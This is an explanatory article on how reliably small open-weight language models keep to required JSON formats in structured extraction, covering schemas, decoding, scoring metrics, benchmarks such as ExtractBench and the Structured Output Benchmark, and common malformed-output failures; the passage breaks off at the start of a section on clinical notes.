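# Output-format compliance of small open-weight language models in structured extraction

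## What structured extraction asks of a small open-weight model

Structured extraction means reading ordinary text and filling a fixed set of fields with the information in it, so that other software can use the result. A hospital may want to turn discharge letters into database rows. A payments company may want to extract the merchant's name, city and phone number from the line of text that comes with each card transaction. For decades programmers did this with hand-written rules and dictionaries, which tend to fail when a doctor words something in a new way. Since about 2023 many have instead used large language models, which are programs trained on a great deal of text to predict how a text continues. These models can often fill a new set of fields by following a written instruction, without further training.

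Small open-weight language models are relatively cheap. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A model is open-weight if its maker lets anyone download them, and "small" here means up to about 15 billion parameters. A model of this size fits on one graphics card or a good laptop. Its weak point is keeping to the exact format that the receiving program expects. A human reader would not mind "Age: 64 years" in place of 64, but a program rejects the record or stores a malformed value. Output-format compliance means how reliably a model's answers keep to the required format.

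### A note and its record

Take a clinical note of two sentences. (Apixaban is a drug that prevents blood clots.)

> The patient is a 64-year-old woman who started apixaban 5 mg twice daily on 12 March 2024. Her blood pressure today was 128/68 mmHg.

Suppose a researcher wants five fields from every such note, as JSON. JSON (JavaScript Object Notation) is a plain-text format in which an object is a pair of braces around named values. Names and text values stand in double quotes, numbers stand bare, and commas separate the pairs. The grammar is strict: a standard parser rejects a comma after the last value, or a friendly sentence before the opening brace. JSON Schema is a companion language for stating which names an object must have and what type of value belongs to each. A schema for the note could look like this:

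```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "age": {"type": "integer"},
    "drug": {"type": "string"},
    "dose_mg": {"type": "number"},
    "start_date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
    "blood_pressure": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["age", "drug", "dose_mg", "start_date", "blood_pressure"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Age is a whole number. The dose is a number that may have decimals, since apixaban also comes in 2.5 mg tablets. JSON has no date type, so the start date is a string in the form year-month-day, and blood pressure has to be a string because of the slash. "Twice daily" has no field at all, and the last line of the schema forbids the model to add one. The correct object is:

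```json
{
  "age": 64,
  "drug": "apixaban",
  "dose_mg": 5,
  "start_date": "2024-03-12",
  "blood_pressure": "128/68"
}
```

*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) is a benchmark of 995 email-style messages. The model gets a message, a schema and one worked example, and must return a single JSON object. The simplest scenario, IT support tickets, has five keys. The hardest, requests to borrow equipment, averages ten keys and includes lists of objects nested inside other objects.

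Even in the easy case, the model has to find the information, copy or normalise it, and write it in the required syntax, all in one pass.

Finding the relevant text is trivial in the apixaban note and often hard in real ones. Wiest, Ferber and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserving large language models for structured medical information retrieval*, had LLaMA-2 look for five clinical features in 500 patient histories. Ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, was easy to locate because the word itself appeared in all 20 reports where it was present. But doctors wrote shortness of breath as "SOB", "dyspnea" or "difficulties in breathing". Sometimes the evidence was a stock phrase such as "10-point review of systems negative", from which the reader has to infer that the patient had none of several symptoms. The smallest model also reported things that were not in the text, in one case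 confusion at admission when the history didn't mention it.

The model must also copy some values and normalise others. It copies the drug name and the blood pressure exactly from the note, but it has to build the date, because the string "2024-03-12" does not appear in the text. The schema designer decides which fields to copy and which to normalise, and real tasks mix the two. *How Small Can You Go?* (Huang, Drietomský and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Mastercard that turns transaction lines into ten fields. The correct values derive from the line but need not be literal pieces of it, because human experts sometimes normalised them, and a field with no information stays an empty string. A program can check a copied value by searching for it in the source, but that test fails for a value that the model was right to rewrite.

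When people talk about compliance, they usually mean syntax, which includes using the data types the schema requires as well as getting the braces and commas right. Tenckhoff and colleagues give the example of the string "42" where the schema calls for the integer 42. Both are valid JSON and carry the right information, but only the integer satisfies the schema.

A model can succeed at any of these jobs and fail at the others. For the apixaban note, an object that gives the wrong age, 46, still passes every formal check. The database can't use an English sentence, even one with all five facts right. Before fine-tuning, one 4-billion-parameter model in the Mastercard study wrote parseable JSON for every record, but only 4% of its objects had exactly the ten required fields. The prompt had given it the extraction rules but no literal schema. The model still got hundreds of the cities and states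 right.

### How the model produces the object

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B each have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. LLaMA-2's tokenizer splits every number into single digits (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023), so the model makes six choices in a row to copy 128/68 and ten to write 2024-03-12.

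At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. The probability of a whole output *y* for a prompt *x* is the product of these steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

If the schema requires an integer for "age" and the model has just written the name and the colon, a digit such as 6 will start an integer. A quotation mark will start a string, and the object will fail the schema whatever follows. The model does not go back to correct an earlier token, and it generates the later ones as a continuation of the mistake. Nothing checks the tokens against the schema during generation, though the prompt may include the schema's text. The exception is constrained decoding, in which software around the model blocks every token that would break the schema.

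The software must then choose a token from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw scores by *T* before turning them into probabilities, and as *T* approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Sampling adds variety, which helps with stories but mostly does harm in a database, so extraction systems tend to use greedy decoding. Huang and colleagues used it, and when they ran each of their models over the full test set three times, the outputs were bit-for-bit identical, including the errors.

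After this kind of training, a model only continues text. Given the apixaban note, it might well write the next paragraph of the patient's history. Instruction tuning trains the model further, to carry out requests. For LLaMA-2, Meta first trained on example requests with suitable answers, then had people compare pairs of the model's answers and trained it towards the ones they preferred. Mistral AI used a simpler method. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023), in *Mistral 7B*, used publicly available instruction datasets and called the result "a simple and preliminary demonstration". Both companies wanted a good conversational assistant, which is not quite the same as a component that outputs one JSON object and stops.

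Input to instruction-tuned models should also follow a particular format, the chat template, which marks where the system instructions end, where the user's request begins and where the answer should start. LLaMA-2's template consists of tags around the instructions, special tokens for the beginning and end of a sequence, and, as *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, the appropriate spacing and line breaks. It is easy to get the template wrong without noticing. Wiest and colleagues had to keep their worked example outside the instruction tags, because when it was inside, LLaMA-2 answered questions about the patient with the contents of the example.

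### The models, from 2023 to late 2026

Meta released LLaMA-2 in July 2023 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B), each as a base model and as a dialogue version, Llama 2-Chat. Only the 7B and 13B models count as small. Their context was about 4,000 tokens, which is tight for a long patient record plus instructions and an example. Mistral 7B followed in September 2023, also with a chat version, Mistral 7B Instruct. Jiang and colleagues reported that it beat LLaMA-2 13B on every benchmark they ran, at little more than half the size. Its context was 8,000 tokens, and the second Instruct version raised that to 32,000, according to *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?* (2024), which chose the model partly because it ran on a consumer laptop. The benchmarks in the Mistral paper cover common sense, general knowledge, reading, mathematics and code, but not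 filling in a schema.

Both models are now outdated, but much of the research on extraction used them. The table lists them with the small models that had replaced them by late 2026.

| Model family | Released | Sizes up to about 15B |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 (Meta) | July 2023 | 7B, 13B |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral AI) | September 2023 | 7B |
| LLaMA 3.1 (Meta) | July 2024 | 8B |
| Ministral 3 (Mistral AI) | December 2025 | 3B, 8B, 14B |
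| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | early 2026 | 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision (Microsoft) | March 2026 | 15B |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | April and June 2026 | E2B, E4B, 12B |
| MiniCPM5 (ModelBest) | September 2026 | 2B |

eWeek's *Mistral 3 Launches for Open AI Era* (2025) covered the launch of Mistral's current small models, and *Ministral 3* (2026) describes base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions at each size. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. Microsoft's newest small model adds image input to an earlier reasoning model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft open-sources multimodal reasoning model with 15B parameters* (2026). For plain text, the older Phi-4 (14B) and Phi-4-mini (3.8B) are more relevant, and Tenckhoff and colleagues tested both. Meta's LLaMA 4 models of 2025 are far too large for this class, and the LLaMA that Mastercard runs in production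 in 2026 is still the 8B model from 2024.

Google released the two smallest Gemma 4 models in April 2026 and the 12B model in June, according to *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* (Gangwar, 2026). The "E" in the smaller two's names stands for "effective", the size of the part that is active while the model runs. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement lists structured JSON output as a built-in feature, which shows how far model makers' priorities have moved since 2023, but it gives no compliance rate.

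The Beijing company ModelBest released MiniCPM5-2B in September. *2B参数！国产“小钢炮”模型开源，打赢12B谷歌Gemma 4* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, still used the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families for comparison. Artificial Analysis, which tests models, ranked MiniCPM5-2B first among open models under 4B parameters. The ranking measures general ability, so a high place does not guarantee that a model will produce well-formed records.

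Some recent releases look small but are not. *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (Constantin, 2026) describes an open Qwen model from August 2026 that uses only 6 billion parameters for any one token. This makes it fast for its size, but the computer normally has to hold all 125 billion parameters in memory, so the model is unsuitable for a laptop.

### Why people run them on their own machines

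The largest commercial models are better at most things, and anyone can pay to use them by the token. Hospitals hesitate because this means sending text to another company's server. Wiest and colleagues write that the European Union does not permit the export of personal health data. That is a strict reading, since EU law allows some transfers under safeguards, but a hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't need to transfer its notes. Tenckhoff and colleagues chose open models for their benchmark for a similar reason, since companies often cannot share sensitive or proprietary information with a commercial cloud service.

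A hospital can only run a model that fits in its available memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, an 8B model needs 16 GB for its weights alone. Quantisation stores each parameter with less precision, and at half a byte per parameter the same weights take 4 GB. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* says the model runs on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. That requires quantisation or similar compression, because 12 billion parameters at two bytes each would take 24 GB.

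The smaller model produced more false positives in Wiest and colleagues' results. Without a worked example in the prompt, LLaMA-2 7B caught every case of liver cirrhosis but also reported the disease in 30% of the patients who did not have it, compared with 4% for the 70B model. A grammar constrained the output, so these were reading errors, not format errors. Later small models can do much better, at least with training on the task. In the Mastercard study, a fine-tuned Qwen3.5 4B reached an F1 score of 96.6%. (F1 combines the share of extracted values that are right with the share of true values that the model found.) Payment lines are much shorter than patient histories, though, so the two tasks are not equally difficult.

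For a payments company, the case for a small model rests more on volume. Financial systems generate billions of transaction lines a day, and Huang and colleagues cite memory, throughput and energy as reasons to replace their existing 8B model with something smaller. Their 4B candidate processed records only 1.2 times as fast as a fine-tuned 8B model, so its main advantage is that it uses less memory. A 270-million-parameter Gemma was nearly seven times faster than the 4B model but clearly less accurate. Mastercard's researchers trained on a desktop workstation and then tested the results on a managed cloud platform, so the term "local" applies only loosely. Open weights let them train the model on their own data and choose where to run it.

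Researchers also have reason to use open-weight models because they need to be able to repeat experiments. A company can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time, whereas a downloaded model stays the same. Touvron and colleagues made this case for releasing LLaMA-2, complaining that the tuning behind closed products is often neither transparent nor easy to reproduce. Reproducibility still depends on people keeping the files. Huang and colleagues could not fully reconstruct their own production model because nobody had kept the fine-tuned weights or the exact settings, only its outputs. The surrounding software can also affect results. When they moved 14 fine-tuned models from the workstation to the cloud platform, most scored about the same as before, but those from the Aya family lost between 2.7 and 5.1 points of F1.

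## How format compliance is measured

Suppose a hospital runs a small model on 100 notes like the one about apixaban, extracting the same five fields, and wants a number for how good the outputs are. Two careful people can score the same outputs at 90% and 47% because they count different things.

### What people count

Let $N$ be the number of documents. For document $i$, let $p_i$ be 1 if a standard parser reads the output without correction and 0 if it doesn't, and let $v_i$ be 1 if the output also satisfies the schema. Then

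$$\text{parseability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{schema validity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i$$

Parseability is a weak test, because an empty pair of braces parses, and so does an object whose only field is a summary of the note. Schema validity rules out both, since the schema requires all five fields, but the record that gives the age as 46 still passes.

To catch the wrong age, someone has to compare the output with a reference answer. Let $K$ be the number of fields per document and $c_i$ the number that match the reference, with $c_i = 0$ if the output is unusable:

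$$\text{value accuracy} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

A score averaged over fields doesn't show where the errors are. A model scores 80% if it gets one field in five wrong in every record, or if it gets a fifth of the records completely wrong and the rest completely right. The second case is much easier to work with.

Joint accuracy counts whole outputs. Let $a_i$ be 1 if every value that matters in output $i$ is correct. Each valid output is then either right or wrong:

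$$\text{joint accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i a_i \qquad\qquad \text{valid but wrong} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i (1 - a_i)$$

Schema validity counts both correct and incorrect outputs that satisfy the schema, so it can rise without any increase in correct records. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave short puzzles to models of under 3 billion parameters and asked for JSON in the prompt. Of all outputs, 61.5% satisfied the schema, but only 12.0% were also correct. The remaining 49.5% were valid but wrong, and these do the most harm because nothing in their format would cause the receiving program to reject them.

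Whole-document exact match, the strictest measure, requires the output to equal the reference object in every value; only the order of the keys may differ. Joint accuracy can be less strict. For example, in a calendar task by Ray, the schema required a title for each meeting, but the checker accepted any title. Both measures are close to what a user wants to know, but they are poor for diagnosis because a stray comma and a wrong drug both count as failures.

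Suppose 80 of the outputs for the hospital's 100 notes parse, all 80 satisfy the schema, and 90% of their fields are correct. The hospital then gets 400 readable fields, 360 of them correct, out of the 500 it wanted.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parseability and schema validity | 80 / 100 | 0.80 |
| Value accuracy, parsed outputs only | 360 / 400 | 0.90 |
| Value accuracy, all documents | 360 / 500 | 0.72 |
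| Joint accuracy | 80 × 0.9⁵ / 100 | about 0.47 |
| Valid but wrong | 0.80 − 0.47 | about 0.33 |

The last two rows assume that errors in the five fields are independent, so a record is wholly correct with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Real errors often cluster, since a confusing note can cause mistakes in several fields. Joint accuracy therefore can't be calculated from value accuracy alone. The same 40 wrong values could fall in just 8 records, leaving 72 wholly correct, or in 40 different records, leaving 40.

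### How scoring choices move the result

The choice of parser can matter more than the choice of model. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, gave maths word problems to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and asked for a JSON object with the reasoning and the answer. Gemma 2 9B put every object inside a code fence, so it scored 0% under a strict parser. A fallback parser, which looked for the answer anywhere in the text, found that 88.4% of the answers were correct. A program with an ordinary JSON parser would get the strict score, while the fallback score mostly measures arithmetic. The more lenient the parser, the less its score depends on format. For example, a regular expression that searches for a number after the word "age" would give full marks to an English sentence.

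Stripping only the fence is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't always help this much. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested nine hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic and collected 681 fenced failures, 640 from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41 from Claude Sonnet 5. Only 48.0% of these outputs passed validation once the fence was removed. Most of the rest had text fields longer than the schema allowed, a problem that hadn't appeared in the parser's error message. Across all first attempts, 75.7% were valid under strict parsing and 85.8% with pure formatting failures forgiven. Verma points out that LLMStructBench recovers the JSON from any surrounding text before scoring, so its validity figures aren't comparable with strict ones.

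Validators also differ in how they handle types. Verma used the default settings of Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against a declared structure. With those settings, Pydantic converts the string "42" to the integer 42 without reporting an error and ignores extra fields. *Benchy* (2026), a proposed standard for describing AI benchmarks, treats an output as invalid if it has a missing field, an extra field or a wrong type. An apixaban record with the age in quotation marks and an added field for "twice daily" would pass Verma's check but fail *Benchy*'s for both reasons. Verma's data contain no type errors, but Pydantic's default settings would hardly have caught any of this kind. Many JSON Schema validators also ignore the "format" keyword unless the programmer switches it on, so "12 March 2024" may pass as a date.

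Scoring also requires a rule for when two strings count as the same. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) uses exact matching for its main score and lists the drawbacks. A model scores zero on a field if it writes "United States" where the reference has "American", omits the prefix "ISBN:" from an ISBN, or writes "First of December" instead of "December 1st". Lower-casing the strings and removing punctuation would not make any of these pairs match.

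Their softer score gives partial credit for shared words. It is the word-level F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both strings. This score can also be misleading. One model gave a product's target age as "25 to 35" when the reference was "15 to 35 years", which is plainly wrong but scores 4/7, or 0.57. When the reference is "American", "American film director" scores 0.50 and "United States" scores zero. String comparison can't determine which differences matter, so it makes sense to choose the rule field by field.

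Singh and colleagues score lists by comparing items position by position, so the right values in the wrong order score zero. This is fair for the lines of a receipt but harsh for a list of side effects, where order usually doesn't matter.

Finally, scores depend on how failed outputs are counted. The hospital's score is 0.90 if the 20 unreadable outputs are excluded and 0.72 if they count as zero. Some studies treat failures differently for different scores. *From Pixels to Structure* (2026), which tests lightweight models that read document images, gives an unparseable output zero on field-level F1 but still computes a separate score by comparing the raw text with the reference character by character. This is fine as long as readers know which score is which. Dropping failures is worse when comparing models, because a model that fails on every hard document is then averaged only over the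 easy ones.

### ExtractBench

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tests extraction from long business documents. It uses 35 PDFs (2,076 pages) of credit agreements, research papers, résumés, sports results and American company filings. Human annotators spent 67.9 hours writing the reference answers. The schemas range from 12 fields for sports results to 369 for the filings, and each field has its own scoring rule. An identifier must match exactly, an amount may be slightly off, and for free text another language model judges whether the meaning is the same.

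Six hosted models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each received every PDF, with the schema in the prompt and no worked example. The models returned valid JSON in 107 of 210 attempts (51%). Only 4.6% of the fields passed. No model produced a valid output for any of the seven company filings.

The 4.6% pass rate counts every field in an invalid output as a failure, and the filings have so many fields that they supply 84% of the total. Without the filings, the pass rate is 28.0%. The team also reports 72.9% accuracy on valid outputs alone, and warns that these come from the easier documents. That figure is hard to reconcile with the published counts. Counted the same way, the 107 valid outputs contain 1,874 schema fields, of which 844 (45%) passed. The 72.9% is presumably an average over something else.

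Measuring accuracy only on valid outputs also changes which models look best. GPT-5 gave valid JSON for only 13 of the 35 documents, yet it had the highest accuracy on valid outputs, 80.4%. Most of those 13 were credit agreements, which had a short schema and were the easiest domain for every model that could open them.

The 103 failures also had different causes. In 41 cases the model returned nothing usable, and in 31 it left a comma before a closing brace. Nine outputs broke off in the middle, and two requests exceeded the context length. The remaining 20 failures were unrelated to JSON. Anthropic's service limits PDFs to 100 pages and rejected all ten credit agreements for both of its models, which therefore scored zero on them. Excluding those 20 raises validity from 51% to 56%. In the sports results, by contrast, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% of fields passed. Nearly all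 the information there is in nested lists of athletes, and a list can fail as a whole even when most of its values are right.

Ferguson and colleagues then repeated the experiment with each provider's structured output mode, which enforces the schema during generation. Validity fell to 37%, partly because every provider rejected the résumé schema. The validity figure counts these rejections as failures, along with malformed answers from the model.

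### The Structured Output Benchmark

The Structured Output Benchmark, by Singh and colleagues, includes small models and scores both the structure of the output and the values in it. JSONSchemaBench, an earlier collection of about 10,000 real schemas, tests only structure. The main part of the Structured Output Benchmark has 5,000 records built from Wikipedia passages averaging 919 tokens, each with a question and a schema. Another 209 records come from scanned documents and 115 from meetings, but every model receives these as text transcripts so that its ability to process images or audio doesn't affect the result. All 21 models ran with greedy decoding and the schema in the prompt. Singh and colleagues work for JigsawStack, the company behind Interfaze-Beta, one of the models tested.

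Three of the models have about 15 billion parameters or fewer. Schematron-8B was trained specifically to turn web pages into JSON. The table includes GPT-5.4, a large OpenAI model, for comparison.

| Model | Schema validity, Wikipedia | Value accuracy, Wikipedia | Exact match, Wikipedia | Value accuracy, scans | Value accuracy, meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 97.4% | 79.8% | 46.8% | 55.7% | not run |
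| Schematron-8B | 99.0% | 75.4% | 38.4% | 54.1% | 15.6% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 90.9% | 72.4% | 38.2% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 48.6% | 54.6% | 18.0% |

Schematron-8B has the highest schema validity of the small models, but Phi-4 extracts values most accurately. On meetings, Schematron-8B's output satisfied the schema 96.5% of the time, but fewer than one in six of its values were correct. The gap between small and large models is modest, and Phi-4 slightly beat GPT-5 on the Wikipedia passages (79.5%) and GPT-5.4 on the scans.

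These value scores are stricter than the plain definition. An output that fails the schema gets zero on everything. An output for a Wikipedia passage also gets zero on everything if the F1 between its fields and the reference fields is below 0.95. An answer that gets nine of ten expected values right and omits the tenth has an F1 of 0.947, so its value accuracy is zero. Harder schemas also weigh more in the average. The figures are good for ranking models, but they don't mean that a fifth of the values Phi-4 wrote were wrong.

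All six strong models in ExtractBench failed on a schema with 369 fields, where the answer alone runs to about 24,400 tokens, so the length of the answer is probably an obstacle for small models too. Phi-4 can't attempt it because its context is 16,000 tokens, which is also why it was not tested on the meetings. But the large models' failure rates can't be applied to small models, whose rates could be higher or lower. Empty answers, trailing commas and page limits each affected particular companies' models, and a downloaded model has no page limit, though it may need separate software to read the PDF. On short texts with modest schemas, a small model may do as well as a large one. The zero on company filings may also not hold for today's best models, since all six models tested date from 2025 and their makers have released newer ones.

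### A score belongs to the whole set-up

A result reported as "Gemma scores 0%" depends on the prompt, chat template, numerical precision, server and parser as well as the weights, though people tend to attribute it to the weights alone.

Small differences in how an instruction is worded can change the compliance rate. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) describes a test in which six models had to return JSON with exactly the requested fields and no other text. Pooled compliance was 13.1% with a positively worded instruction, 16.1% with a negative one and 20.6% with one phrased as something to avoid. Almost all the failures were outputs that didn't parse.

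The connecting software can move the score much further. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) sent the same tasks and schemas to one hosted model, GPT-4o-mini, through six Python set-ups. Schema validity ranged from 32.8% to 100%. A fault in the connecting code seems a more likely cause than a real difference between libraries. Each item ran three times, and many of the low results are at or near 33.3%, as they would be if one run in three had worked. The set-up with no framework scored 38.8% in the main run but 100% in a smaller test by the same team, and anyone who saw only the first result would probably have blamed the model.

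The effect of quantisation is harder to judge because quantisation can interact with the scoring. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models of under 2 billion parameters at 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit precision. The tests measured trustworthiness, but the paper's argument also applies to extraction. A scoring error that changes with precision can create an apparent effect of quantisation, whereas an error that is the same at every precision can shrink an apparent effect but not create one. Two common ways of scoring multiple-choice questions gave estimates of the effect that correlated at only 0.10, when noise alone would have allowed about 0.77. In extraction, a 4-bit model might read the notes as well as before quantisation but add code fences more often, which would cause a large loss of joint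 accuracy under a strict parser.

Results can also depend on the serving program. Ray ran the same models with the same enforced schema on vLLM and SGLang. Two Qwen models gave matching results on both, but SmolLM2 1.7B did not. Ray recommends that reports name the exact model version, tokenizer, decoding engine, schema, hardware and any software patches. The prompt, template, quantisation, parser settings and output length limit also belong on that list. Singh and colleagues stopped every answer at 2,048 tokens, and an object cut off there is invalid even if everything before the cutoff was correct.

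### Repeated runs

Running the same documents several times tests consistency but doesn't increase the sample size, so three runs over 100 documents still give a sample of 100. With 80 valid outputs out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for schema validity is about 71% to 87%. Shapiro and colleagues correctly treat the number of distinct items as the sample size and the repeats as nested within items.

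Repeated runs under greedy decoding may show no variation. At Mastercard, for example, three runs gave identical results. It can then be more useful to repeat the step of preparing the prompt. Galeone and colleagues had another model rewrite the system prompt in five independent runs. For Qwen 2.5 7B on advanced maths, joint accuracy averaged 34%, with a confidence interval from 21% to 48%. In two of the runs the model doubled the backslashes in its formulas, the parser didn't recognise them, and the score fell to nearly zero.

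Sampled outputs vary, and a simple way to compare them is to count identical ones. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) uses a stability score based on how far the most frequent output leads the second most frequent, with zero for a tie. But this method treats a record with one changed letter the same as a completely different one.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STED and Consistency Scoring*, measure degrees of difference. STED stands for Semantic Tree Edit Distance. It treats each JSON object as a tree, with fields as branches and values as leaves. At each level it pairs the branches of one tree with those of the other in the cheapest possible way, so their order doesn't matter, and it judges names and texts by meaning, not spelling. If the matched pairs cost $d$ in total and the two trees have $n_1$ and $n_2$ branches at that level,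 the similarity is

$$\text{STED} = 1 - \min\left(1,\ \frac{d + 0.1\,|n_1 - n_2|}{\max(n_1, n_2)}\right)$$

The consistency score then depends on how much these similarities vary between runs. With $\hat\sigma$ for their standard deviation, divided by the largest value it could have,

$$\text{consistency} = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 2\hat\sigma}\right)^{20}$$

The power of 20 makes the score fall steeply as $\hat\sigma$ rises, to 0.67 at a $\hat\sigma$ of 0.01 and 0.15 at 0.05, so a score of 0.67 doesn't mean that a third of the outputs disagree. As written, the formula also gives a perfect consistency of 1 when ten outputs all differ from one another by the same amount, because the standard deviation is then zero. The average similarity should therefore be reported with the score.

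STED is also lenient about field names, which must be exact in extraction. When Wang and colleagues replaced every field name with a synonym or a different spelling, the similarity was still 0.86. A database that requires "start_date" will not accept "startDate", so STED can supplement a schema check but can't replace it.

Wang and colleagues ran 75 prompts ten times each at nine temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. None of their six models was a small open-weight one; the closest was Llama 3.3 70B. Its structural consistency was about 0.83 at both the lowest and highest temperatures, while its content consistency fell from 0.39 to 0.22. Some of the prompts asked for quizzes, where varied content is acceptable. Extraction usually has one right value, so the same drop would mean that more records were wrong in at least some runs.

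A model can also be consistently wrong. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured whether models apply a concept the same way across related prompts, rather than across repeats of one prompt. In its medical case study, the more consistent models were more prone to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after accounting for their benchmark scores.

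## Why small models produce malformed or wrongly wrapped output

A model can extract every fact from the apixaban note correctly and still return a record that the database rejects. The table shows the common structural failures, most of them on the five-field schema. Eliquis is a brand name of apixaban.

| Failure | What the model writes | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | `Here is the record: {"age": 64, ...` | Parser |
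| Code fence | A correct object between two lines of triple backticks | Parser |
| Missing comma or bracket | `"age": 64 "drug": "apixaban"` | Parser |
| Unescaped character | `"drug": "apixaban ("Eliquis")"` | Parser |
| Unquoted value | `"blood_pressure": 128/68` | Parser |
| Number written as a string | `"age": "64"` | Strict schema check |
| Wrong key | `"patient_age": 64`, or the whole record inside `"result"` | Schema check |
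| Missing key | No `"start_date"` | Schema check |
| Schema echo | `"age": {"type": "integer"}` | Schema check |
| Empty list | `"drugs": []`, if the schema asks for a list of drugs | Usually nothing |
| Endless repetition | `"drug": "apixaban twice daily twice daily twice daily ...` | Parser, once the length limit cuts it off |
| Truncation | `"start_date": "2024-03-` | Parser |

A program can detect a failure when the parser raises an error. But an empty list returned by mistake is identical to the correct output for a note that mentions no drugs, so only comparing the output with the source will reveal the mistake. Paraphrased values are a different problem, because the structure is valid but the content has changed.

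On short texts, broken syntax has become fairly rare. Singh and colleagues found parse failures in fewer than 2% of records for 19 of their 21 models, and none for six. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model slightly too large to count as small, was much worse, with 659 unparseable outputs in 5,000.

Many serving programs also have a JSON mode, which pushes the model to produce a JSON object without enforcing a schema. *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026) tested 26 models on sorting 228 entities into a fixed set of categories. Even in JSON mode, some models put greetings, stray text in other languages or traces of their reasoning in or around the field values. Phi-3.5 (3.8B) gave unusable output for 83.3% of the entities.

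### LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B in 2024

Small models from the 2023 generation often returned the whole answer in the wrong format. In *Query-OPT*, Laskar, Khasanova and colleagues (2024) gave models a meeting transcript of about 12,000 tokens and around eight questions about it. The models had to return one JSON array with a short summary for each question. LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct, Together's long-context variant, never produced the required format, while Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 did so about 95% of the time.

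Among the other small models, Phi-3-small (7B) reached about 90%, while Qwen2 7B and Phi-3-mini (3.8B) stayed at or below 70%. In one failure, Qwen2 answered seven questions with a single new question. GPT-4-Turbo, a far larger commercial model, scored less than 50%.

The test set had only 35 transcripts, so 95% means about 33 of them. The scoring was also fairly lenient, since an answer that wasn't correct JSON still counted if a general parser could recover the summaries. But the gap between the two families is too wide for either to explain. The gap also appeared when Laskar and colleagues repeated the test on reading-comprehension questions, where the LLaMA variant complied 2% of the time and Mistral 96%.

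Treating "early 7B models" as one group therefore hides a large difference. The zero is still limited evidence about extraction, because the task was summarising meetings and the LLaMA variant was weak at it. When it answered one question at a time, its summaries scored 10.3 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, compared with 26.4 for Mistral's. Meta's own Llama 2-Chat might have behaved differently, but its context was too short for the transcripts.

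Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, did test the chat version, at 13B, on tasks that needed no JSON at all. The model had to return a relation code, a list of topic labels or the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Without an example in the prompt, it often answered in some other form:

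| Task | Required answer | Answers in an inconsistent form |
|---|---|---|
| ChemProt (chemicals and proteins) | One of six relation codes | 14% |
| HoC (cancer research abstracts) | Topic labels separated by semicolons | 22% |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | A letter from A to E | 32% |

A human reader could have used many of these answers. The model would open with "I'm happy to help!", go through the options and name the right letter at the end. In other cases it didn't address the request, and instead congratulated the user on choosing correctly or asked for the list of topics. On HoC, another 32% of the answers failed in this way. Adding a single worked example to the prompt cut these failures from 102 to zero and the inconsistent answers from 69 to 23.

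*Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data* (Grothey, Odenkirchen and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3 8B wrote valid JSON for 98% of pathology reports, while the earlier Llama 2 models failed to do so for up to 54%.

### Seven small models on clinical notes

Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025), in *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on intensive care notes. They compared JSON with XML, which encloses each value in named tags, and YAML, which relies on line breaks and indentation.

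There was no schema. With an open prompt, the model had to extract everything in the note and invent suitable field names. Three targeted prompts covered medications, symptoms and demographics separately. All runs used greedy decoding with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The prompt specified a code fence, and the scoring program removed it where necessary, so fences didn't count as failures. The figures are parseability in per cent.

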